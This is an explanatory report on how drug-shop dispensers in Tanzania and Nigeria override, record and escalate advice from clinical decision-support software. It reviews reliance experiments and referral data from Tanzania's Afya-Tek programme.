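# Override, record-keeping and escalation rules for AI decision support used by medicine sellers and other frontline health workers

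## Medicine sellers, decision support and the three safeguards

Drug shops are small private businesses that sell medicines over the counter, and in many poor countries they are where a sick person first asks for help. The seller is usually a dispenser, meaning someone who sells medicines in a drug shop or pharmacy without being qualified as a clinician or pharmacist. When a customer brings a symptom rather than a prescription, the dispenser has to judge what the illness probably is and whether a shop is the right place to treat it. Health programmes have recently begun to give dispensers decision support, which is software that suggests a diagnosis, a treatment or a referral for each patient. The software and the dispenser both sometimes make mistakes, so programmes rely on three safeguards to catch them: the dispenser may reject the advice, someone records the reason, and doubtful or severe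 cases go to a supervisor or a hospital.

### Who the sellers are

Tanzania licenses its drug shops as Accredited Drug Dispensing Outlets (ADDOs). The scheme began in 2003 to replace an older class of shop whose untrained staff often sold prescription medicines illegally, according to Embrey, Vialle-Valentin and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding the Role of Accredited Drug Dispensing Outlets in Tanzania’s Health System*. *Monitoring, reporting and regulating medicine quality* reports that the country had 14,036 ADDOs by 2019 and 1,775 registered pharmacies in May 2020.

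In *An assessment of the malaria-related knowledge and practices of Tanzania's drug retailers*, Thomson, Johanes and colleagues (2018) count 49 prescription-only medicines that an ADDO may stock, including the standard malaria treatment and some common antibiotics. Sources disagree on whether ADDOs may sell these antibiotics without a prescription. *Non-prescribed antibiotic dispensing practices for symptoms of urinary tract infection* describes them as lawful only on prescription, while Embrey and colleagues counted selling an antibiotic without one, for a child with signs of pneumonia, as recommended practice.

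Dispensers are trained in a course that lasts five or six weeks, depending on the source. *Increasing Access to Subsidized Artemisinin-based Combination Therapy through Accredited Drug Dispensing Outlets* reports that dispensers in its pilot already had at least a year of training as nurse assistants, and that the course covered danger signs (symptoms such as convulsions that call for urgent referral), referral and record-keeping. Haroun, Sambaiga and colleagues (2022), in *A human centred approach to digital technologies in health care delivery*, interviewed 32 dispensers and owners in Kibaha, a district west of Dar es Salaam. Most of the dispensers were women, and their other jobs included nursing in a health facility.

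Nigeria's counterparts are patent and proprietary medicine vendors (PPMVs), who need no formal education to get a licence. OlaOlorun, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Nigerian stakeholders’ perceptions of a pilot tier accreditation system*, report that vendors range from people who can just read and write to retired nurse-midwives. The licence lets them sell pre-packaged, over-the-counter medicines but not antibiotics. A pilot scheme in Lagos and Kaduna sorts vendors into three tiers by health qualification and gives them four weeks of formal training. Outside the pilot, most learn by apprenticeship. Oladepo, Oyeyemi and colleagues (2019), in *Malaria testing and treatment knowledge*, surveyed 160 rural vendors in 2013 and found that 83% had been apprentices, for three and a half years on average, while a quarter had completed any health professional course. National policy lets vendors sell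 malaria medicines and recommends that they test for malaria first.

Residents of Ibadan and Kano said they went to these shops because treatment was cheap and available on credit, and because the illness had seemed mild (Bamgboye, Ogunwale and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding malaria treatment patronage from informal healthcare providers in Nigerian urban settlements*). Vendors also keep long hours and charge no consultation fee. In Kibaha, dispensers mentioned the long waits at clinics, and adolescents valued the shops' privacy. The description "first stop" fits Nigeria better than Tanzania. Oladepo and colleagues cite a national survey in which 46% of Nigerians with malaria symptoms went first to a chemist or vendor. In the Tanzanian household survey by Embrey and colleagues, 31% of people with a recent acute illness used an ADDO, but only 17% went there first. Even so, 49% of the medicines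 these patients received came from an ADDO, so many customers must have seen somebody else before going there.

### A working day in Kibaha

Dispensers in Kibaha told Haroun and colleagues that they worked 9 to 13 hours a day. Shops in town served 30 to 70 patients, and rural shops served 10 to 20. Customers with a prescription took at most 4 minutes to serve, and those who needed assessing took 8 to 25 minutes.

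The dispensers could not say which type of customer was more common. If the split is even and an assessment takes 16 minutes, 70 customers would fill roughly twelve hours for a dispenser working alone. Typing a reason for one minute after every assessment would add 35 minutes to that day. If the software asked for a reason only when the dispenser rejected its advice, in say one assessment out of five, this would add seven minutes. A call to a supervisor is harder to fit in, because the dispenser may have to wait for an answer while other customers are at the counter. In a rural shop, 20 customers would take a little over three hours on the same assumptions, so time is not the obstacle there, but a few villages in the district had unreliable electricity and network coverage.

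The paper system is unreliable. The Pharmacy Council, the national regulator, issues register books for recording the probable diagnosis, the medicine and any referral, but at times it sends none and dispensers write in whatever book they have. Donor money paid for printed referral forms in 2007, but the supply then stopped. Some dispensers made copies, and many refer patients by word of mouth. Each form has a section for the clinic to complete and the patient to bring back, but patients seldom do so, and the dispenser rarely learns whether they reached the clinic. Once a month dispensers count their child cases by hand and send the totals to the Council by phone, but Haroun and colleagues doubted the accuracy of those counts. A digital log of rejected advice would therefore have no dependable paper log to replace. Dispensers welcomed the idea of decision support, provided it matched their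 training and did not require them to answer too many questions.

### Three kinds of software

Rule-based tools follow a fixed tree of questions that clinicians have written, usually from national guidelines. The same answers always produce the same advice, and a supervisor can trace which answer led to it. The weak points are a wrong answer typed in at the start and a patient whose illness the tree does not cover.

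Image readers apply machine learning to a photograph, for example of a malaria rapid diagnostic test. This test is a small strip on which lines appear after the user adds a drop of blood. The output is limited to positive, negative or invalid, and a dispenser holding the strip can look at the lines herself.

Language models generate text in reply to typed or spoken questions. They can respond to cases that no written rule covers, but users cannot easily tell which sentences rest on a guideline. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists advice that departs from local guidelines among the risks, and cites tests in which models such as GPT-4o, since superseded, scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. PATH also notes that much less is known about frontline clinicians' experience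 in poorer countries than in rich ones.

An override is a user's decision to reject all or part of a suggestion. With an image reader, overrides are easy to spot because the two results differ, for example when the dispenser records "negative" and the software reported "positive". With a rule-based tool, the user departs from the suggested path at an identifiable step. If a language model gives six sentences of advice and the dispenser follows four, whether that counts as an override depends on how the designers chose to log it.

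The override reason is the user's explanation for the override, chosen from a list or entered as free text. Escalation means passing the case to someone with more training or authority, on the spot, by phone or by referral. The key figure for referrals is referral completion, the share of referred patients who reach the place they were sent to.

### One feverish child

In a hypothetical case, a mother brings a feverish two-year-old to a rural Nigerian medicine vendor who has a rule-based tool on a phone and a box of malaria tests. Such a visit is more likely in Nigeria than in Kibaha, Tanzania. In one southwestern Nigerian state, 37.4% of caregivers surveyed for *Care-seeking behaviour of caregivers for suspected malaria in under-five children* had gone to medicine vendors or pharmacies, whereas people in Kibaha said they took sick under-fives straight to a clinic.

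The tool begins with danger signs, where it has most to add. When Oladepo and colleagues read out a list, 38% of vendors recognised convulsions as a danger sign of severe malaria in a small child, and 11% recognised difficult or fast breathing. If a mother says her child had a fit that morning, the screen shows an instruction to refer at once. The vendor can still override it and sell a fever medicine, and about a third of the surveyed vendors did not say they would refer a child with severe malaria. The reason for an override matters because "The family cannot pay for transport" points to a need for money or a vehicle, whereas "It was only shivering" points to a clinical judgement that somebody should check that day. If the vendor accepts the advice, escalation starts with a call to a nurse and a referral note, though the mother may not make the journey.

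If there are no danger signs, the tool calls for a malaria test, which only 3 of the 160 vendors said they would use for a child under five. If the test is positive, the tool recommends a medicine and a dose. Following this advice could bring a large gain, since only a third of the vendors named the right medicine at the right dose. The vendor might still override part of the advice, for instance because the shop has run out of the child's formulation.

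If the test is negative, the tool advises against malaria medicine, but the mother may still want it. A health worker in Kibaha told Haroun and colleagues about a child with diarrhoea who had tested negative at the facility. The mother did not trust the result and bought malaria medicine at an ADDO the next day. The health worker blamed poor communication between the clinic and the shop. A customer can overrule both the software and the seller, and if the log offers only clinical reasons, the seller cannot record that this happened.

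Better-trained staff narrow these gaps but don't close them. In *Guideline-concordant care and outcomes for pediatric malaria cases*, Dieci, Nekesa and colleagues (2026) followed 239 children under five with fever at 39 Kenyan pharmacies where more than half of the providers were clinicians. Staff tested 69% of the children, and only 3% of those who tested negative got malaria medicine. But 21 of the 97 children with confirmed malaria did not get it.

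### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Over-reliance, which researchers also call automation bias, is following advice without checking it, including when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. The aim is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

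It is tempting to treat every override as a sign that the safeguard works. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a warning against that. The AI advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and those overrides hit correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice (20.8 percentage points against 9.7). The participants were not choosing blindly: by division, they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. They lost out because right advice was three times as common. In general, if the software errs at rate $e$, and users reject wrong advice at rate $w$ and right advice at rate $c$, then the share of overrides that reject a real error is

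$$\frac{ew}{ew+(1-e)c}$$

At the rates at which participants overrode good and bad advice, more than half of overrides would reject bad advice only if the software were wrong more than about 42% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, more than nine in ten overrides would reject good advice. The more accurate the software, the better users must be at telling good advice from bad for the right to override to do any good.

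The two errors also differ in the harm they can cause. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) contends that designers should guard against over-reliance first, because a user who acts on a wrong answer may give a wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. That holds when ignoring the software is the cautious choice, but ignoring advice to send a convulsing child to hospital is dangerous.

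### Why a doctor's safeguard may fail in a shop

An override protects the patient only if the user can recognise bad advice, which is hard even for specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises the wider pattern as novices following poor advice and experts discounting good advice. A dispenser with a six-week course would be expected to behave more like a novice. However, in the one small test with Tanzanian dispensers, reported in *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking* (Salim, Allen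 and colleagues, 2023), they switched to random AI advice in only a quarter of cases.

Besides lacking knowledge, dispensers may feel unable to challenge a prescription. Dispensers in Kibaha sometimes received prescriptions they thought were wrong for the patient's symptoms, and filled them anyway. "Because it is written by the doctor, what else can you do?" one asked. They had no way to contact the prescriber, and patients disliked being sent back. An override button does little for a dispenser in that position unless she also believes she is allowed to use it.

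A PPMV depends on sales, so a referral can mean a lost customer, and advising that no medicine is needed brings in no money. Embrey and colleagues found that when people posing as parents of a child with a cold asked Tanzanian ADDOs for an antibiotic by name, 85% of the shops sold one. An override in a drug shop may therefore reflect clinical doubt, a customer's demand or the seller's wish to make a sale, and sellers have little reason to record the last of these where the regulator might read it.

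Sellers also need someone to call when they escalate a case. A hospital doctor can usually ask a nearby colleague, but an ADDO answers to a district pharmacist and to visiting inspectors, who check stock and training certificates. In Nigeria, the Pharmacists Council planned for each pharmacist to oversee several vendors, but that phase had not begun when OlaOlorun and colleagues wrote. In *Facing up to reality*, Mendelson, Afari-Asiedu and colleagues (2025) want medicine sellers to have simple treatment algorithms, remote consultation with experts, referral procedures and digital records. They also want regulators to monitor whether sellers comply with the algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with a right to override unless someone reads the sellers' reasons for overriding.

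Three questions therefore apply to any programme that puts such software in front of a dispenser, nurse or community health worker:

- Can the user override? A button is not enough if the user lacks the knowledge to doubt the advice, or expects a penalty for departing from it.
- Is the reason recorded and read? A reason that nobody reviews costs the user time and changes neither the software nor the training.
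- Does an escalated patient reach care? A referral on a screen counts for little until the patient arrives and someone treats her.

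## An experiment with random AI advice in Tanzanian drug shops

The finding that Tanzanian dispensers switched to random AI advice in a quarter of cases comes from a very small experiment. In November 2022, Salim and colleagues gave eight ADDO dispensers a tablet with ten written cases, and they released the results as a preprint in February 2023. Nobody appears to have published another experiment on over-reliance among dispensers since then, so the experimental evidence is limited to these 80 decisions. Four of the five authors worked for Elsa Health, a company that was testing decision support in these shops as part of the Afya-Tek programme.

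### Ten cases on a tablet

All eight dispensers were women who owned smartphones and used WhatsApp, but only two had heard of AI. They had spent about a year helping the same team evaluate an AI tool in their own shops, so they may have carried their opinion of that tool into the experiment. A medical doctor ran each session and told the dispenser only that she was testing a new tool.

The dispenser read a case and chose the most likely illness from four similar ones. The tablet then always displayed a different illness, which she believed was an AI's choice. No AI was involved. The program picked at random from the three illnesses she had not chosen, and it gave no explanation. If she chose influenza from a list of bronchitis, pneumonia, bronchiolitis and influenza, the tablet might display pneumonia. She could then keep her answer, switch to the one displayed or choose one of the other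 two.

The doctor then announced a "correct" answer, not necessarily the true one, to make the AI look accurate. According to the abstract, the tool was framed as "always correct", but the methods section does not make clear whether the doctor backed the AI in every case.

Dispensers kept their first answer in 55 of the 80 cases (68.75%), adopted the AI's in 20 (25%) and changed to a different answer in 5 (6.25%). One dispenser never adopted the AI's answer, while another adopted it in seven of her ten cases. (The preprint's discussion gives the highest individual figure as 80%, which does not match its results table.) She accounted for more than a third of the adoptions, and without her the adoption rate falls to 13 in 70, or 19%. Because the eight dispensers differed so much, their average is a very imprecise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of dispensers, the 95% confidence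 interval for the adoption rate would run from about 7% to 43%.

### Whether one switch in four is a lot

Salim and colleagues call the 25% "very high" because the advice was random and came without reasons, but the dispensers' own first answers were hardly better than that advice. The dispensers were right in 25 of 80 cases (31.25%), and the AI's random picks were right in 22 (27.5%). Guessing every time would give 20 right answers on average, and 25 or more about one time in eight.

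So how much did switching cost? Suppose a dispenser's first answer is right with probability $p$. The random tool can be right only when she is wrong, and then it has one chance in three. If she switches without regard to whether her answer was good, her expected accuracy in that case changes by

$$\frac{1-p}{3}-p=\frac{1-4p}{3}$$

The expected loss from switching is zero at $p=0.25$, because the user is replacing one guess with another. At the dispensers' 31.25%, it is about 8 percentage points, so 20 switches would lose fewer than two correct answers. A user who was right 80% of the time would lose about 15. The dispensers may even have gained if they switched mainly when their first answer was a guess, but the preprint does not report accuracy after switching.

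Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on the definition. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call people over-reliant if they trust AI advice when they would make a better decision alone. The experiment could hardly have detected over-reliance of this kind, because the dispensers were so rarely right on their own. If over-reliance means following advice without checking it, some of the 20 switches probably qualify, but nobody asked the dispensers why they switched.

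The suggestions did influence the dispensers. They switched to the AI's pick 20 times, and to the two other illnesses offered in each case only five times in all. If the AI's pick had been no more attractive than either of the others, they would have switched to it two or three times.

A dispenser who believed the doctor saw the AI proved right and her own first answer proved wrong, perhaps several times in a row. Deferring to a tool with that record would be sensible, and by this standard the dispensers switched too seldom. The researchers had expected them to start following the AI consistently once it seemed reliable, and were surprised that they did not. The dispensers switched ten times in the first five cases and ten times in the last five, so there is no sign that the doctor's announcements had any effect. By contrast, in the radiologist experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the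 supposed AI was right about the first ten mammograms and made wrong suggestions only after that.

The dispensers rated the tool 4.5 out of 5 for reliability and 4.75 for helpfulness to clinicians. These ratings are understandable, since a doctor had vouched for the tool. But the tool chose its advice at random, and the same dispensers had rejected most of it, which shows how little a satisfaction survey can reveal about software.

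The 55 kept answers don't show that dispensers were thinking critically, which the authors offer as one possibility. Only 25 first answers were right, so at least 30 of the kept answers must have been wrong. If switching had nothing to do with accuracy, about 38 would have been wrong. The record looks the same whether a dispenser weighed the symptoms again or simply didn't like to back down. The authors also suggest that some dispensers may have wanted to prove themselves, which is plausible with a doctor watching. Recording a one-line reason after each decision would have helped to separate these explanations.

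### Unfamiliar illnesses and no option to refer

Salim and colleagues observed that dispensers changed their answers more often for conditions they rarely see, such as alcoholic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood after heavy drinking), and for sexually transmitted infections. Their results, regrouped by case, support the claim about rare conditions better than the claim about sexually transmitted infections.

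| Case, in order shown | Kept first answer | Switched to the AI's | Switched to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Emphysema | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Alcoholic ketoacidosis | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Allergic rhinitis | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Bronchiolitis | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Urethritis | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Amoebic infection | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Severe malaria | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Bacterial vaginosis | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Tonsillitis | 4 | 3 | 1 |

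Ketoacidosis stands out, with five of the eight dispensers taking the AI's answer. The pattern is weaker in the other cases. Three dispensers switched on bacterial vaginosis, but three also switched on tonsillitis, which drug shops presumably see often, and one switched on urethritis. The preprint also reports that dispensers took 2.3 cases on average to start relying on the AI. Every dispenser saw the cases in the same order, and for four of the seven who ever switched, the first switch came on the third case, ketoacidosis. The average may therefore reflect the position of that case more than how quickly trust grows.

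If dispensers rely on software most when they know least, it needs to be most reliable on the cases a shop should not treat. For somebody with ketoacidosis or severe malaria, the right decision in a drug shop is to send the patient to a hospital, whichever illness it is. The tablet did not offer referral as an option, so a dispenser who thought "I don't know, she should see a doctor" still had to pick one of four diagnoses, and the data could not show a good decision to escalate. This also weakens the paper's inference that 31.25% accuracy proves a need for better diagnostic support. The dispensers did badly at telling apart similar illnesses, several of which were outside their normal work, but the experiment never tested whether they could recognise a patient who needed referral.

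Reliance on AI advice could be higher or lower in a working shop than in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had used practitioners on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine had used paid online workers with no stake in the result. This suggests that dispensers with real customers would rely on the advice less. But the dispensers in the experiment had no queue at the counter, and a busy seller has less time to question the advice.

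### Larger experiments with other users

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, published in August 2026, reports the closest later experiment. The fieldwork took place in August 2024 with 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan. ASHAs are village women whom the Indian government trains for a few weeks as community health workers. Their formal training therefore resembles a Tanzanian dispenser's, but the participants had 15 years of experience on average, and ASHAs do not make their living selling medicines.

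Each woman looked at four mock-ups of a WhatsApp chatbot answering a health question and said whether she would follow the advice. Half the answers were wrong. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, participants said they would follow 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. On questions where the official rule conflicts with village life, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth, they said they would follow 61.7% of the wrong ones. The two rates for wrong answers are practically the same, since they work out at 37 of 63 and 37 of 60, yet the researchers conclude that ambiguity weakened the women's judgement.

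How the chatbot introduced its advice mattered far more. One version told a story about a fellow ASHA, and participants followed 90% of its wrong answers to routine questions and all of its wrong answers to harder ones. Another version cited the state health department, and participants followed only 9.1% of its wrong answers to routine questions (1 of 11) and 7.1% of those to harder ones (1 of 14), while still following about nine in ten of its right answers. The groups were small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The women also liked the safer version least. It won 11 of its 61 comparisons with the other chatbots, while the storytelling version won 53.

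Participants explained that the official wording made them slow down and compare the advice with their training rather than simply follow it. That depends on having training to compare it with and feeling entitled to disagree. Dispensers in Kibaha did not feel entitled to challenge a doctor's prescription, so official wording could well make drug shop staff more likely to follow the advice.

These rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 25% in Tanzania. The ASHAs gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the 58.7% includes those who already held the same mistaken belief. The Tanzanian dispensers answered first and the AI always contradicted them, so the 25% includes only those who changed their minds.

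Experiments with pharmacy staff have used licensed pharmacists, who are far better trained than dispensers. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists checked photographs of filled prescriptions against a reference image. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice that the researchers had set to be wrong 21% of the time. Alone, they wrongly rejected 5.4% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI told them to reject a correct bottle, this rose to 18.8% among the half who were not shown how confident the AI was. Because the same pharmacists also worked without AI, the rise can fairly be attributed to the advice. The Tanzanian experiment lacked this comparison. Overall, the pharmacists still did slightly better with the AI than without it (about 93–94% of decisions right, against 91.3%),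 since most of the advice was good and they could check all of it against the picture.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, gave 50 licensed pharmacists a similar task and showed them the advice either alongside the case or afterwards, to study how their trust shifted. The timing of advice matters for drug-shop software too, because a dispenser who must enter her own diagnosis first leaves a record of what she thought before seeing the advice.

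### Whether explanations help

Salim and colleagues suspected that dispensers would have used the advice more sensibly if it had come with reasons, and proposed testing this next. The evidence from comparable users is discouraging. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, India, while they tried a mock app for detecting jaundice in newborns. The workers photographed a doll coloured yellow. The app reported moderate or severe jaundice and displayed two pictures, simplified from standard methods, showing which features had counted most towards the result.

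Most of this did not work as intended. The health workers thought the pictures showed symptoms of jaundice, and the colours confused them because they already associated certain colours with certain meanings. They treated the app's estimate as definite, and some doubted their own expertise when it differed. They still wanted the explanations, partly because they thought patients would trust them more. In *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) found a similar wish among 20 ASHAs who tried a chatbot for practising difficult conversations. Several proposed playing its voice to reluctant families. Using an explanation to persuade a patient does not help a health worker catch a mistake. The jaundice study cannot show whether explanations change how often people follow wrong advice, because it consisted of interviews and the app reported jaundice every time on dolls made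 to look jaundiced.

Simpler signals have a little more support. Half the American pharmacists saw a chart of how confident the AI was. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a correct bottle, these pharmacists followed the advice in 13.8% of their decisions, compared with 18.8% among those who saw no chart. The chart also seemed to help with the more dangerous error of approving the wrong drug, but each pharmacist saw only two such cases, and those with the chart made 25 right decisions out of 30, against 23 for those without it. *ASHABot* (2024) cites "explorable" explanations, which let health workers change their inputs and see how the AI responds, and credits them with reducing over-reliance among ASHAs.

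Hunter and colleagues propose a "reliance drill", which needs no explanation on the screen: an organisation plants mistakes in AI advice and checks whether its staff notice. A drug-shop programme could do this with practice cases, so that no patient is at risk, and could add "refer" to the possible answers. If dispensers were told the true answer afterwards, they would see the software fail, which the Tanzanian sessions were set up to prevent. But *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people who have seen a program make a mistake stop trusting it even where it outperforms them. A drill therefore also has to include good advice and count how often dispensers reject it.

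## Referral from drug shops to clinics in Tanzania's Afya-Tek programme

Afya-Tek links drug shops in Kibaha district with public clinics and with community health workers, who visit people at home. Referral is central to the programme, but the random-advice experiment, which was part of the work to test AI for Afya-Tek, gave dispensers no way to refer a patient. Dillip, Kahamba and colleagues (2024), many of whom worked for the organisations that built and ran Afya-Tek, describe the programme and report on its first three years in *Using digital technology as a platform to strengthen the continuum of care*.

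The decision support is rule-based. Its questions and advice come from Ministry of Health guidelines and the official lists of medicines that an ADDO may sell. The AI pilot was separate and ran only in selected shops.

### Three apps and one sick child

Community health workers, dispensers and clinic staff each have their own version of the app, in Swahili and English. Local government assigns at least one community health worker to every village or neighbourhood. These workers register each household, visit on a schedule and ask about danger signs. If they find one, the app prompts them to send the patient to a drug shop (a "linkage" in the programme's terms) or a clinic (a "referral"), depending on how serious the sign is. *Afya-Tek*, an account of the plans published before the launch by D-tree, the organisation in charge of the software, states that community health workers carry no medicines.

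Dispensers use the drug-shop app to screen people who walk in. If a mother brings her child to a shop in Kibaha and the dispenser enters a convulsion, the app prompts the dispenser to refer the child to a clinic immediately. The clinic's app then lists the child's symptoms, the time of the referral and whether it came from a shop or a community health worker. When the mother arrives, a clinic worker confirms her arrival in the app. The status on the community health worker's app changes to "Received", and the health worker gets a prompt to visit the family and check that the child was properly treated.

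The clinic's confirmation triggers that home visit, so a mother who takes her child home instead of to the clinic won't trigger one. Dillip and colleagues describe no alert for patients who fail to arrive. Unless the community health worker notices that the status hasn't changed, the child who most needs a visit may not get one.

The home visit itself may be a problem for adolescents, 7,867 of whom the shops served in the three years. A girl who went to a dispenser for privacy may not want a neighbour with a phone to come to her home afterwards.

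### Whether the dispenser hears back

D-tree planned for both dispensers and community health workers to track the patients they had referred, and Haroun and colleagues described the same plan. But in the account of the finished system, the "Received" status appears only on the community health worker's app.

A fingerprint scan may once have given the dispenser another way to learn the outcome, if the mother brought the child back to the shop. Community health workers initially took fingerprints when they registered people, and a scan at home, in a shop or at a clinic brought up the patient's latest referral information. The programme dropped fingerprints in autumn 2021, after a year of repeated problems with them. Patients still have an ID number linked to their profile, so a dispenser may be able to look up a returning customer. But Dillip and colleagues don't mention any message to the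 dispenser when a patient reaches the clinic.

The digital system seems to have kept one of the main faults of the paper one. A dispenser who refers ten children and hears nothing back cannot tell which of them needed referral, so her judgement is unlikely to improve. Notifying her looks easy, because the clinic already records each arrival and the software already sends that record to another person's phone.

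### What the 89% covers

Community health workers started registering people in July 2020, and the full system, including the drug shops, started in November. By June 2023 it connected about 240 community health workers, 110 ADDOs and 53 health facilities. The programme's best-known result, a completion rate of 89%, comes from its unpublished final report.

| Route | Number by June 2023 | Completion rate |
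|---|---|---|
| Community health worker to clinic | 38,100 | 89%, both of these routes together |
| Community health worker to drug shop | 24,300 | 89%, both of these routes together |
| Drug shop to clinic | 4,203 | No separate figure |

The table follows the body of the paper, where the 89% refers to patients sent by community health workers. In the abstract, the 89% is the share of all referrals that health facilities attended. An earlier conference abstract supports the narrower reading. Mahmoud, Kafwimi and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracts of the 9th Tanzania Health Summit*, reported that 85% of community health workers' referrals and linkages were completed, but gave no completion rate for dispensers' referrals.

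Even if the broader version is right, the dispensers' own completion rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Dispensers made only 4,203 of the 42,303 referrals to clinics, or about 10%, and community health workers made the other 38,100. An overall rate of 89% would mean that roughly 37,650 patients arrived, and community health workers could have referred all of them.

The narrower version has a different weakness, which is that it combines trips to a clinic with trips to a drug shop. The shop is usually closer, so people probably complete that trip more often. If every patient sent to a drug shop went there, the completion rate for clinics would be

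$$\frac{0.89\times 62{,}400-24{,}300}{38{,}100}\approx 0.82$$

Even this value, the lowest consistent with the published figures, is high. The programme paid community health workers a monthly stipend that depended on performance, and they could return to families they already knew. Dispensers don't receive the stipend and often don't know where their customers live, so there is little reason to assume that those customers are as likely to go to the clinic.

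The programme's backers make larger claims. Fondation Botnar, which funded Afya-Tek, puts referral completion at 90%, "three times higher than typical health programmes", in *Improving maternal, child and adolescent health in Tanzania*. D-tree's later overview, *Afya-Tek*, claims a "3-fold increase in completed patient referrals" but gives no starting figure. The first claim compares rates, but the second may only be a count, which would triple if health workers issued three times as many referrals and the same share of patients went.

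### What dispensers did with the patients they screened

The shops screened 48,552 people who had come without being sent. If all 4,203 referrals came from this group, dispensers referred 8.7% of the people in it. The earlier abstract gives over 3,000 referrals from over 35,000 screenings, which is about the same rate.

The paper does not report how many of these customers had danger signs, so it is unclear whether a referral rate of 8.7% is too low. Community health workers referred patients to clinics on 6% to 8% of their home visits (the paper gives two totals for the visits, 626,000 and 492,000). Most people they visit are well, while many drug shop customers are ill, so one would expect dispensers to refer a much larger share. The small difference might mean that dispensers ignored some prompts, or that many customers had a cold or wanted contraceptives.

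The treatment figures are just as hard to interpret. Of the children with pneumonia symptoms, 33% received amoxicillin, the recommended antibiotic. Of the children with diarrhoea, 34% received oral rehydration salts and zinc. Some of the others may have gone to a clinic, and in other cases the parents may have been unable to pay, the shop may have run out, or the dispenser may have sold something else. Dispensers can enter what they sold, so the programme could have compared the medicine with the advice for each child. But because the reasons are missing, it could not have told whether the shop had run out or the dispenser had deliberately overridden the advice.

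D-tree's *Barriers to Medicine Access* reports that the share of children with diarrhoea who got both oral rehydration salts and zinc has risen from 13% to 30% since the programme began. There was no comparison district, so some of the rise may have happened without the programme. The study also found that antibiotics were often overused.

### Why the app saw so little use

Dillip and colleagues list low use in drug shops among the programme's difficulties but do not quantify it. A rough estimate from the totals is 14 clients per shop per month, based on 48,552 clients across 110 shops over the 32 months from November 2020. Adding all 24,300 people sent by community health workers raises this to 21, so the average shop still used the app less than once a day in a month of 26 working days. A quiet rural shop in Kibaha has about ten customers a day, or 260 a month, and a shop in town has several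 times as many. Most of the other customers may have been outside the app's scope, because it was meant for mothers, young children and adolescents.

In Uganda, Awor, Wamani and colleagues (2015), in *Drug seller adherence to clinical protocols with integrated management of malaria*, analysed 7,667 child visits to 44 drug shops between October 2011 and June 2012. The shops recorded these visits in a standard paper register, at a rate of about 19 children per shop per month. The average Afya-Tek shop screened fewer walk-in clients per month than that, even counting all ages. The districts and customers were different, but low use in Kibaha can't be explained by dispensers' unwillingness to keep records alone.

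Money is a more likely explanation. Dillip and colleagues acknowledge that ADDOs want to make a profit, and conclude that any programme in the shops should also help them sell medicines. Screening takes time and may end in a referral. All users received mobile data and airtime, but only community health workers received a stipend. A dispenser who expects to lose a sale can avoid the prompt by not opening the app. This is the easiest form of override, and it leaves no record in the software.

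The proposed remedy, paying shops through extra sales, would encourage dispensers to open the app but not to refer patients, and might discourage referral. A small payment for each patient who reaches the clinic would be a better incentive to refer, although it could lead dispensers to refer children who don't need to go.

Technical problems added to the burden. The fingerprint scan was an extra step for each customer, and removing it made the app quicker to use but made it harder to match customers to their profiles. Many customers may have had no profile, because the programme had registered only about 60% of the district's population by the 2022 census. Patients who reach a clinic count as arrivals only if the staff there can find their referral. D-tree had planned the system for places with weak networks and unreliable electricity, but poor internet connections were still an obstacle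 because a referral has to reach the clinic's phone, ideally before the patient does. Where clinics kept their phones also caused problems. If the phone is in a locked office when a mother arrives with her child, the child may be treated while the referral stays open.

### Declining the prompt

The published description of the drug-shop app does not make clear whether a dispenser could decline a referral prompt. Dillip and colleagues write that the system "prompts" her to refer, which suggests that referral was advised rather than enforced, but they mention neither a button for refusing nor a place to enter a reason. She could always ignore the prompt and sell the medicine, because the app did not control sales.

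Whether this would be recorded depends on how the software stores referrals. Afya-Tek runs on OpenSRP, an open-source platform that the Tanzanian government has chosen for community health. OpenSRP's *FHIR Task Based Referrals Software Requirements Specification* sets out the process for a different project, which used Tanzanian referral forms and had apps for community health workers and clinics but none for drug shops. In that process, the software creates a referral only when the health worker fills in the form and saves it. The referral is labelled "Referred" at first, "In-Progress" once someone at the clinic opens it, "Complete" when they mark it as done, and "Expired" if it is not completed within seven days.

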